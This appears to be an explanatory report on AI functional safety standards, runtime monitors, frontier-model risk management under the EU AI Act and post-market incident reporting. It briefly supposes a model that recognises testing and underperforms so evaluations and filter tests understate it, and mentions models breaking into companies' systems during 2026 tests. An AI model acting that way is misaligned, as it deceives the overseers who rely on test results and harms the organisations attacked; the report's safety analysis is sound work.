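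A model's errors also depend on its input. After training, most models give the same output for the same image, so their mistakes are systematic even when they look random. Suppose a model processes ten images a second and misses one person in 100 during tests. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing someone for a whole second would be 0.01¹⁰, which is almost zero. But ten images of a worker crouching in grey overalls on a grey floor are nearly identical, so the model may miss that worker in all ten, and again the next day.

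Test results hold only for data like the test data. If the company buys new overalls or moves a lamp, the figure of one in 100 may no longer apply, even though the model hasn't changed. A programmer can usually fix one rule without changing the others, but TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles other risks. More pictures of crouching workers might make it worse at spotting people behind boxes, so the engineers have to repeat all the tests.

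TR 5469 suggests four checks on the test data. The data should include every dangerous situation in the risk analysis, cover the reasonable variations of each, and be large and diverse enough. The model's results should also stay stable when an image changes in ways that a person would ignore. These checks are worthwhile, but they depend on the risk analysis. If the risk analysis leaves out crouching, for example, the test images could pass all four checks without showing anyone crouching.

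### Three arrangements

TR 5469 covers three ways of combining AI with a safety function. The AI can be inside the function, as when the camera model stops the arm. A conventional function can guard a machine that AI controls, as the scanner now guards the arm. Or engineers can use AI to design the function, for instance to write the safety controller's code. The result is then ordinary software, which engineers can review and test in the usual way, provided they don't rely on the AI tool to check its own work.

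The report then offers an example of a classification scheme, which sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | At the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A model orders the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no such decisions | A model warns that the scanner's window is dirty |
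| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code that orders the stop |
| B2 | A development tool, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The planner moves the arm in ways that cause more stops or fewer |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer counts castings |

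The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards, such as a simple formula with a few coefficients that a person can check. In Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gap. Class III is AI for which they can't identify such methods. A single product may contain several classes. For example, the code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

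Class I technology can be used at any level under existing standards. Class II technology needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. When ISO/IEC published the report in January 2024, they knew of no adequate methods for Class III technology at those levels, so it can be used only at level D. Level D is also the only level where the scheme allows a model to keep learning during operation.

The boundary between Class II and Class III is important, but the scheme gives no numerical test for it. A supplier who wants to sell a camera model has an obvious reason to decide that its extra methods are good enough. The boundary between levels C and D also matters and is easy to overlook, because the AI is outside the safety function in both. If the arm's planner is Class III, the owner has to isolate it well enough to reach level D. A planner that could change the scanner's settings over the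 factory network would not qualify.

### What a guard does

A conventional guard lets engineers prove something about the machine without having to understand the model that runs it. At the robot cell, it works like this:

1. The scanner measures the distance to the nearest object on the floor many times a second.
2. The safety controller compares this distance with a minimum. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 metres in that time, so the guard must act while the person is at least that far from the arm's reach, with a margin for measurement error.
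3. If the object is too close, the safety controller cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes, whatever the planner is ordering.
4. The arm stays still until someone has checked the cell and pressed a reset button outside the fence.

The guard could be less disruptive if the arm slowed down as something approached. The arm might then need only 0.25 seconds to stop, and the minimum distance would fall to 1.6 × 0.35 = 0.56 metres. This matters commercially because very tight limits can make the AI pointless. TR 5469 observes that a machine under such limits ends up behaving like its limiter.

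It also cautions against checking only the model's commands when a machine has momentum. An arm already swinging fast towards the fence may hit it even if the next command is harmless. The guard therefore has to account for the arm's position and speed, and intervene while braking can still prevent a collision. Control engineers can calculate in advance which combinations of position and speed leave enough room to stop.

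A guard can fail along with the AI if both depend on the same things. If the owner removed the scanner to save money and let the guard use the planner's cameras, steam from a nearby washing station could hide a worker from both. At the water plant, the limiter that shared a sensor with the controller missed about 6% of dangerous doses, so it could not have exceeded SIL 1 however reliable its electronics were. Two neural networks trained on the same images can share a weakness even if they use separate cameras. TR 5469 recommends varying the development teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors.

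A guard also needs a safe state to put the machine into, and stopping isn't always safe. If a robot's gripper opens when the power goes off, a guard that cuts the power will make it drop a heavy casting, perhaps on the person the guard was protecting. A gripper that springs shut solves this. The problem is much harder for a driverless car in the fast lane of a motorway, where stopping abruptly could cause a crash. Its backup has to steer to the side of the road, which means recognising lanes and other traffic. If only a learned model can do that, the backup is as hard to verify as the system it replaces.

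### When nothing is broken

The car industry has its own version of IEC 61508, called ISO 26262, with levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 deals with random and systematic faults, while ISO 21448 covers *functional insufficiencies*, which matter most for complex sensors such as cameras and radar. A function is insufficient when it can't cope with a situation even though it works as its designers specified. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

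An insufficiency usually does no harm until something triggers it. A camera that produces poor images against the light is harmless at noon but dangerous when the car drives into a low sun behind a white lorry. ISO 21448 classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For known hazardous situations, engineers can improve the function or narrow its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work, for instance by forbidding automated driving in low sun. They then look for unknown hazardous situations through simulation and road tests.

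Nobody can count the situations that remain undiscovered, so the search ends when the people running it judge that it has gone on long enough without finding a new one. The same statistics apply as for a fleet that has driven a given distance without a death.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Engineers take the vehicle's safety requirements, assign some of them to the AI system, and derive more detailed requirements for its data and models. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists sources they can use for these detailed requirements, including a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation. Its worked example is a module that detects whether a car is still inside the area where it may drive itself. A requirement for such a module might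 set the maximum delay in detecting that the car has left the area. If the model can't meet a requirement, the engineers may have to change the vehicle's safety design, so *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* recommends repeated feedback between model development and vehicle safety design.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a serious gap in this scheme. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already converted an acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for its AI components. Engineers have not done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over. The conversion is difficult because one error rate can correspond to very different risks. A model that misses a pedestrian in one image out of 30 may do no harm if the misses are scattered, because it detects the pedestrian in the next image. If the same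 number of misses occur in a row, the car could fail to detect the pedestrian for a second or more.

### Monitors that watch the model

When no simple sensor can detect a danger, engineers can use a *runtime monitor* to watch the model for signs of error while the system operates. The monitor can compare each input with the training data, check whether the output is plausible, or examine activity inside the network. TR 5469 advises caution about all three methods. Simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

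*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents FAME, a system for catching perception errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Before the car is in use, FAME's software turns a safety rule written in formal logic into a small monitor. The monitor then checks the perception system's output against the rule during driving. A rule could require, for example, that a pedestrian detected in front of the car does not vanish from the output a moment later. In a demonstration on an autonomous vehicle's perception system, FAME detected 93.5% of the critical safety violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

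This result is useful because a rule about vanishing pedestrians is far easier to write than a description of every pedestrian. But FAME missed 6.5% of the violations, or about one in 15. A safety function with that miss rate would be in SIL 1, while SIL 3 requires missing fewer than one in 1,000. The percentage also depends on which violations the demonstration included. Such a monitor can't catch an error that breaks none of its rules, such as never detecting a pedestrian at all.

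*Taming Silent Failures* proposes pairing an AI component that has an ASIL D task with a monitor that engineers verify to a lower level, such as ASIL B. ISO 26262 lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts, but if one part meets only ASIL B, the other must meet ASIL B too. The engineers would still have to show that the AI component reaches ASIL B, even though they wanted a monitor because that component is hard to verify. If they can show only that it reaches ASIL A, the monitor has to meet ASIL C. If they can't show that it reaches any level, the monitor has to meet ASIL D by itself.

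### Rules on the way

TR 5469 is guidance, so no company has to follow it. Requirements are due in a technical specification with the same title, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TS 22440). BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, the British notice of the proposal, lists the same three arrangements. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which contains the requirements, in May 2024. Part 3, on examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Committee drafts need further approval before publication and can change.

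European law will come sooner. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an independent body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It must also assess such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. This is stricter than the AI Act, which lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance.

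The Machinery Regulation also prohibits the control system of a self-evolving machine from making the machine act outside its defined task and range of movement. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions, keep the data for a year, and correct the machine at any time. At the robot cell, a fence and a mechanical stop could keep the robot within its range of movement regardless of what the model had learned.

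It is less clear which models count as self-evolving. A narrow reading excludes any model that its maker froze before sale, so the camera model could be exempt from the compulsory outside assessment. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* gives a broader reading, under which even a pre-trained model may count if its behaviour adapts during operation. Intertek is a testing company and would gain business from the broader reading, though that doesn't make it wrong. A frozen model can be just as hard to verify as one that keeps learning, so the narrow reading would exclude many of the products that most need outside assessment.

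Assessors will have little guidance at first. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the regulation. The July 2026 regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties also removed machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The European Union instead told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months, manufacturers will therefore be subject to the outside assessment before the detailed AI requirements apply. Until then, they can use the AI Act's harmonised standards where these cover the same matters.

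### Should learned models reach the highest levels?

The main argument for keeping learned models out of SIL 3 and SIL 4 is that it is hard to show they are reliable enough. By the rule of three, the owner of the robot cell would need 3,000 staged entries without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the camera model belongs in SIL 3. A patient team could stage that many, but the entries would have to be independent and resemble real ones, and the team can't know in advance who will walk in or why.

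For functions in constant use, the requirement is about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years for a single machine. Conventional systems can't run that long before release either. Their engineers can instead calculate the failure rate from the parts and check the program against its specification, but neither method works well for a neural network.

Supporters of admitting learned models can reply that conventional devices have blind spots too. A scanner at ankle height doesn't detect someone leaning over the fence. Engineers accept such devices because they know where the blind spots are, but people can still be injured in a known blind spot, and a camera might cover it. For some dangers, the only alternative to a model is a person watching a screen. Engineers commonly assume that an operator fails to respond properly to about one alarm in ten, which is the bottom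 of SIL 1, so a model wouldn't have to be very good to do better.

Both sides have a point, and a good deal depends on what the model is allowed to do. Suppose the scanner and its controller miss one person in 2,000, which is within SIL 3. The owner adds a camera model that can also stop the arm, and it misses one person in ten. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss someone is

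0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. A mediocre model has made the cell ten times safer. Now suppose the owner lets a better model cancel the scanner's stops when it sees a cart, and it mistakes one person in 100 for a cart. The chance of missing someone becomes

0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0105,

or about one in 95. The cell has dropped from SIL 3 to SIL 1, although this model makes a tenth as many mistakes as the other.

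A sensible rule would let learned models add a stop at any level, provided they can't interfere with the conventional guard, and would count their contribution only as far as the evidence supports it. A model should be allowed to cancel a stop only if it is supported by the same evidence as the guard itself. The owner of the robot cell may dislike this rule, having bought the camera to reduce stops for carts. A cheaper solution is to give the carts their own gate, which opens only when the arm is still.

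This rule helps little with a car that depends on a model to see the road. The designers can require less of the model by lowering the car's speed or restricting where it drives, but few people would buy a car limited to walking pace. A manufacturer could also collect the evidence from a large fleet. Ten thousand cars driving ten hours a day would complete 30 million hours in 300 days, which could in principle support a SIL 3 claim from experience in less than a year. The software would have to stay the same throughout, or the manufacturer would need a good argument that each update left the earlier evidence valid. Without such an argument, monthly updates would restart the count each time, and no version would accumulate more than about 3 million hours.

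## Managing risk in general-purpose models

Hazard analysis starts from an intended purpose and defined conditions of use. Engineers can specify both for a model that only interprets road scenes or stops a robot arm, so they can say what safe operation would mean. A general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write software and discuss an illness, so they can't define either narrowly. A purpose as broad as "answer questions and carry out tasks" isn't enough for an engineer to identify who might get hurt, how, or who would be there to prevent it.

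Products built on a general-purpose model are easier to analyse than the model itself. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a general-purpose model from a system that contains one. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that originally combined the model GPT-3.5 with a content filter. A company that sells a system for one task can state the system's purpose, but the model's developer may not know that the system exists.

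### One error in three products

Suppose a model misplaces a decimal point once in every 10,000 numbers it copies, for example by copying 25 as 2.5. A recipe app uses the model to copy old cookbooks, a hospital uses it to copy doses into patients' discharge letters, and a water plant uses it to enter the strength of each delivery of caustic soda into the controller.

| | Recipe app | Hospital | Water plant |
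|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers copied a year | 10 million | 200,000 | 50 |
| Errors a year | 1,000 | 20 | 0.005 |
| What catches them | The cook, usually | A pharmacist, 19 times in 20 | The limiter, 99 times in 100 |
| Effect of an error that gets through | A bland dinner | A patient takes a tenth of the right dose | The controller takes the soda for a weak solution and orders ten times too much |
| How often that happens | Often, but it hardly matters | Once a year | Once in 20,000 years |

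The recipe app makes fifty times as many errors as the hospital but has the lowest risk. The same error causes an underdose at the hospital and an overdose at the water plant.

The developer can measure the error rate and may find that most errors come from faded scans, but it can't see how carefully the pharmacist checks the letters or how the limiter is wired. The hospital and the town can find out those things, but they can't inspect the training data, and they may not notice when an update makes the errors more common. To estimate the risk, someone has to combine both kinds of knowledge.

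*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Oxford University, reports that no standard method exists for doing this. The review uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems. It adds that the roles overlap. Some companies both develop models and sell products that use them, and a customer who trains a model further becomes partly its developer.

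### An operational design domain for each use

Khlaaf's solution is to stop trying to assess a model for everything at once. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, and nobody certifies "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, within an operational design domain like those that engineers write for driverless cars. Her version for AI has five categories, which the hospital could fill in like this:

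| Category | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Application | Human health: copying doses into discharge letters |
| Users and other people involved | Doctors, a pharmacist who can correct the letter, patients |
| Vector (where a hazard enters or spreads) | Scanned prescriptions, the model, the printed letter |
| Protected characteristics | Age, language, disability |
| Assets | Patient records, staff time |

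Assessors then look for hazards that arise when the categories interact. Children's doses, for instance, are often small decimals such as 0.25. If the hospital considered age together with scanned prescriptions, it would have reason to test whether the model makes more mistakes with children's doses.

Khlaaf's example is a skin cancer detection program trained on too few pictures of darker skin, which makes it more likely to miss cancer in users with darker skin. Her template rates this hazard 2B, meaning "critical" severity and "probable" frequency. She omits the method for estimating frequency from her proposal because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The operational design domain can therefore help assessors find a hazard, but they need other evidence to justify its frequency rating.

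A harder problem is that users can leave the domain immediately. If the hospital's tool has a chat window, a doctor can ask it which drug to prescribe, and it will probably answer. The hospital can prevent this by removing the chat window, so that the tool accepts only a prescription and produces only a letter. Restricting a public chatbot in this way would remove most of its value. Its domain would be stated only in the terms of service, and Guide 51 would still treat the doctor's question as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

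An operational design domain is therefore most useful to a company that can enforce it. It also does little to reduce dangers that arise before there is a product, as when models broke into real companies' systems during the 2026 tests.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced models usually rely on *capability thresholds*. A threshold describes a dangerous capability, and the developer commits to particular safeguards once a model has it. The developer doesn't have to estimate how likely the harm is. Aviation regulators do set a limit on likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks.

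Anthropic has a lower threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel types. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this judgement but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

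Some invented scores show why this is difficult. Suppose the threshold is 80 points on a test, and a company's last three models scored 50, 56 and 61. The trend suggests about 66 for the next one. To be careful, the company decides to introduce the safeguards at 70. This margin works if the next model scores 72. If it scores 90, the company finds out only when it tests the model, and may then need months to build safeguards it didn't expect to need yet. It can delay the release, but its own staff may already be using the model.

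A test can also underestimate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers may give a model fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will. Suppose a model completes a difficult step in one attempt out of 20. It will usually fail if testers try once, but someone who tries 50 times has a

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

Even an accurate test of a model measures only part of the risk. In a hypothetical ransomware attack, criminals must get into a small company's network, take control of its files and collect the ransom without being caught. Without AI, their chances at the three steps are 50%, 20% and 10%, so one attack in 100 succeeds. If a model raises the first two to 80% and 50%, four in 100 succeed. At 2,000 attacks a year, the number of victims rises from 20 to 80. If the model also makes attacks so cheap that criminals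 attempt twice as many, the number of victims rises to 160. A test of whether the model can write malicious code would not measure the number of attacks or the difficulty of collecting the ransom.

Researchers have begun building risk estimates from steps like these, and Ziosi and colleagues mention a method that others have applied to nine models of cybersecurity risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests sorting advanced AI systems into tiers by the harm they can be expected to cause and setting safeguards for each tier. Expected harm is closer to what Guide 51 means by risk. Estimating it works reasonably well for ransomware, because there have been many attacks to learn from. For novel biological weapons, the probabilities would mostly be guesses, whereas outsiders can at least test a model against a capability threshold.

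### Arguing that a model is safe enough

A safety case sets out the whole argument that a model is acceptable to release, since passing a test doesn't show this by itself. Critics can then see what each part of the argument depends on. The sketch below is for an invented model that people can use only through the developer's servers. The overall claim is that, for six months after release, the risk of the model helping someone make a biological weapon is acceptable.

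| Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't give a beginner decisive help | It scored well below the threshold on tasks written by biologists | The testers got as much out of it as a determined user would |
| Filters would block that help anyway | Testers made 600 attempts to get past them, and all failed | Real attackers will use similar methods |
| Nobody can use the model without the filters | An outside firm reviewed the company's security | No employee will steal the model |
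| The company would notice a failure and act in time | Staff detected a practice attack within an hour | Someone is always watching |

If real attacks resemble the tests, the 600 failed attempts give 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 200 succeeds (by the rule of three). That rate may still be too high if an attacker can keep trying, so the second claim depends on the fourth.

The case has two lines of defence, but both could fail for the same reason. If there is a 10% chance that the first claim is wrong and an independent 10% chance that the filters don't work, the chance that both defences fail is only 1%. But a model might recognise that it is being tested and underperform. It would then seem less capable than it is, and testers trying to get past the filters would see few dangerous answers. The chance that both claims are wrong could then be closer to 10%. The limiter that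 shared a sensor with the controller had the same kind of fault, which is easier to find when the argument is written down.

Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases for some risks. They also question whether the method, which engineers developed for mature systems whose hazards they understood, suits such a fast-changing technology. They cite Leveson's view that it is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and a well-organised document may make readers too confident that no such danger exists. The column of weakest assumptions only partly solves this problem, because the people who fill it in can list only the assumptions they have noticed.

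### The EU Code of Practice

European law combines several of these methods. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The term means risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Independent experts, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake among the chairs, drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help providers show that they comply. Providers can choose whether to sign the code, and following it does not conclusively prove that they comply.

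The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission updates it.

A provider must complete the chapter's full process at least once before putting a model on the market. The risk of cyberattacks is a useful example of how the process works.

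1. **Identification.** The provider must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It also has to look for others. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as the ransomware attack on small companies.
2. **Analysis.** The provider gathers evidence from past attacks, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of figures or simply a word such as "moderate".
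3. **Acceptance.** The provider compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in terms of the model's capabilities. It must add a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people might get around.
4. **Mitigation.** If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the process before going ahead. It may also have to restrict the model or withdraw it.

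The safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and releasing it first to users the provider has vetted. Filtering is the closest of these to making a product safe by design, the approach Guide 51 ranks first. According to Ziosi and colleagues, filtering may prevent a model from learning complex science, but it is less effective against simple tendencies such as abusive language. Providers must also protect the model from theft, unless a better one is already free to download.

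Before release, the provider sends the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that explanation. The report is close to a safety case. It must also state the provider's assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into their systems, but the provider has to describe those systems only as far as it knows about them. The developer of the model in the hospital's letters could therefore follow the code without ever learning about the pharmacist.

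### Four responsibilities

The code also requires each provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The table shows an arrangement that the code presumes sufficient for a large company.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The head of research or of products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk assessments and checking how the work is done | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
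| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |
| Oversight | Supervising the whole process | A committee of the board |

The executive whose work creates a risk owns that risk, because that person can change the model or delay its release. The same executive usually wants to release the model, so the chief risk officer must be independent of research and products.

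The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) studies how providers should interpret these rules. It concentrates on the definition of the four responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It analyses the wording and purpose of the rules, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers providers a detailed checklist. The code separately requires providers to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without access to the company's computers, for example, a chief risk officer can't check the research team's results.

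All four people can do their jobs well and still enforce a lax limit, because the provider chooses how much risk is acceptable. The code does at least require providers to set their tiers in advance. A provider can update its tiers later, but it must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office the new version within five working days. CSET therefore slightly overstates the rule when it says that setting tiers in advance stops providers from adjusting their tolerance when a release is near.

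Gipiškis and colleagues argue that accepting a risk takes moral as well as technical judgement, and that a company's engineers and managers should investigate what society finds acceptable rather than make the moral judgement alone. The code is less demanding. It requires a provider to state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions, but the provider can answer that they don't.

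The AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests and ask for corrections. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access is not enough while providers partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Biological risk assessments show why something like this is needed. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that providers use different methods, points of comparison and report formats. A regulator who reads two reports may therefore be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

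### Where practice departs from older standards

Ziosi and colleagues compare current practice with established risk management at each stage, from planning to mitigation, and sort the problems they find into three types. From planning to the decision on whether to accept a risk, they list 30 problems: 14 conflicts with established methods, ten cases where agreed methods are poorly applied, and six where scientific consensus is lacking. These counts are only a rough guide, because Ziosi and colleagues say that a stage with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand less well.

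One conflict is over how to add up risks. Developers tend to decide separately whether each risk is acceptable, and rarely explain how they judge the total. The water plant's two risks could be added roughly, because both were rates of harm to people. A developer may have to combine a small chance of a biological attack with frequent discrimination and some loss of public trust, and there is no agreed way to do that.

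Another gap concerns the point of comparison. Many developers measure *marginal risk*, the amount a new model adds to the risk that already exists. They may compare it with their own last model, a competitor's model or a world without AI. Suppose every company accepts a release that adds up to 10% to the current level of risk. After ten such releases, the level could be

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as high, although each company kept to its limit. A fixed limit on the total would prevent this, but no single company controls the total.

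Some of the gaps would be easier to close. Companies often leave out safety margins, although the EU code requires them. Less is known about how companies decide to let their own staff use a new model than about how they decide on public releases. This matters because companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

Ziosi and colleagues attribute six problems to a lack of consensus, and five of them concern risk analysis. Researchers don't agree on how to keep tests valid as models improve, or on how well test results predict harm in the real world. They also disagree on how to build risk models that cover enough of the ways harm can happen, and how to trace harmful output to a model without invading users' privacy. The sixth problem is that many safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests, are too new for anyone to know how often they fail.

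Analysts still disagree about how much outside testers should see. Studies cited by Ziosi and colleagues suggest that testers who see only a model's answers miss some of its risks. Access to the training data or the model's inner workings would help them, but it would also create more opportunities for theft and could expose trade secrets. The EU code compromises on access. Unless a model is clearly as safe as an earlier one, its provider must give enough independent testers free access to the most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

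## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

Testers examine a model for a few days or weeks, and then people use it for years. During that time the facts behind a risk estimate can change, so the provider has to keep checking whether the risks it accepted at release are still acceptable.

### Why estimates go out of date

In the example of the hospital where a model copies 200,000 numbers a year into discharge letters, the model makes 20 errors a year, and one gets past the pharmacist. If the hospital bought new scanners that produced fainter images, and the model started to misread one number in 2,000, it would make 100 errors a year, and five would get past.

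The people around a system can change as well. A pharmacist who finds 19 errors in 200,000 numbers has little to keep her alert. If she begins to miss one error in four, five wrong doses a year reach patients, as many as with the new scanners, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. If both changes happen, 100 × 0.25 = 25 wrong doses a year reach patients.

Updates are harder for the hospital to notice, because the developer may replace the model with a version that reads faded print better but handwriting worse. The average error rate could then fall while the error rate for handwritten prescriptions rises.

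Some errors are too rare for any reasonable test to catch reliably. Suppose the model copies the wrong drug's dose once in every million numbers. A test on 30,000 numbers has about a 3% chance of including such an error. But if 500 hospitals use the product to copy a total of 100 million numbers a year, the error happens about 100 times. A supplier that hears from all the hospitals could learn of it within weeks, if someone recognises the error and reports it.

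### The monitoring loop

The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* divides the work after release into collecting information, reviewing it and taking action. It uses the AI Act's definition of a *post-market monitoring system*, which covers everything a provider does to gather and review experience from use to find out whether it must take immediate corrective or preventive action.

For the discharge letters, the supplier would want the pharmacist's corrections, complaints from patients, the type of scanner, and the version of the model that produced each letter. Most of this information is at the hospital, so the supplier has to arrange to receive it. It then has to be reviewed by someone who understands the product and can get a fault fixed or a version withdrawn.

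The reviewer also needs a rule for when to act. The pharmacist normally makes about 1.6 corrections a month. Suppose the supplier investigates whenever there are six or more in a month. If errors occur independently and nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 14 years. If the new scanners have made errors five times as common, the rule has an 80% chance of raising an alarm in the first month.

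The same rule fails completely when the pharmacist gets careless. Her corrections drop from 19 a year to 15, which looks like an improvement, but the number of wrong doses reaching patients rises fivefold. To notice this, the hospital needs a measurement other than her number of corrections. It could add 100 false doses a year to her queue and remove any she misses before the letters go out. A careful pharmacist would find about 95 of them, and a careless one about 75.

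Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found similar blind spots when they wrote eight criteria for escalating AI incidents and tried them on ten cases, including cyberattacks, psychological harm and failures among several agents. Whether a criterion works depends on its definitions, the available data and the rule that triggers action. If the definitions or data have gaps, even a well-written rule can miss the event it was meant to catch.

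Under the AI Act, a provider that learns its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall gets the product back from the people who have it. Neither is automatically the safest choice. If the hospital's staff mistype one dose in 1,000 and the model misreads one in 2,000, switching off the model and having staff type the doses would double the errors. Going back to the old scanners would be better.

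### Incidents, hazards and near misses

In 2024 the OECD defined an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms it lists include injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human or labour rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Guide 51 instead uses *hazard* to mean a source of harm, such as caustic soda.

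A *near miss* is an event that luck or a last safeguard kept from causing harm. At the hospital, a patient who falls ill after taking a tenth of the right dose is an incident. A wrong dose that the pharmacist catches is a near miss. An installed version of the model that misreads handwriting, but has not yet been used on a handwritten prescription, is a hazard that hasn't come close to hurting anyone. The OECD's definition of a hazard covers the last two cases, but a safety team should count them separately, because near misses show how often the safeguards are needed.

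Definitions of "incident" vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the word for events that caused or could have caused harm, including near misses. The Federation of American Scientists, which has proposed a US reporting hub, would start with the OECD's two terms because there is no universally agreed definition.

Public databases of AI incidents, including the OECD's own monitor, draw heavily on news reports. They show what kinds of failure occur, so a safety team that has never considered voice cloning can learn about it there. But they can't show how often a system fails, because news reports rarely include the number of times people used it without trouble. Trends in these databases are also unreliable. If journalists cover one failure in 50 this year and one in 20 next year, the database grows two and a half times as fast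 even if the number of failures stays the same.

The press also can't report incidents that nobody has noticed, such as the break-ins that Anthropic found only by searching its own records. Such cases are likely to become public only if the company has a duty to report them and looks for them.

### Who must report, and how fast

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. This authority is the national regulator for products on sale. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than a fixed deadline.

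Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, but the code of practice for these models does.

| What happened | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of practice: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
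| Breach of EU law that harms people across several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

Several of these deadlines can apply to one event. If the water plant's controller burned fifty people, its supplier would have 15 days to report the accident. The supplier would have 10 days if one of them died, and 2 days if the accident permanently disabled the town's water supply.

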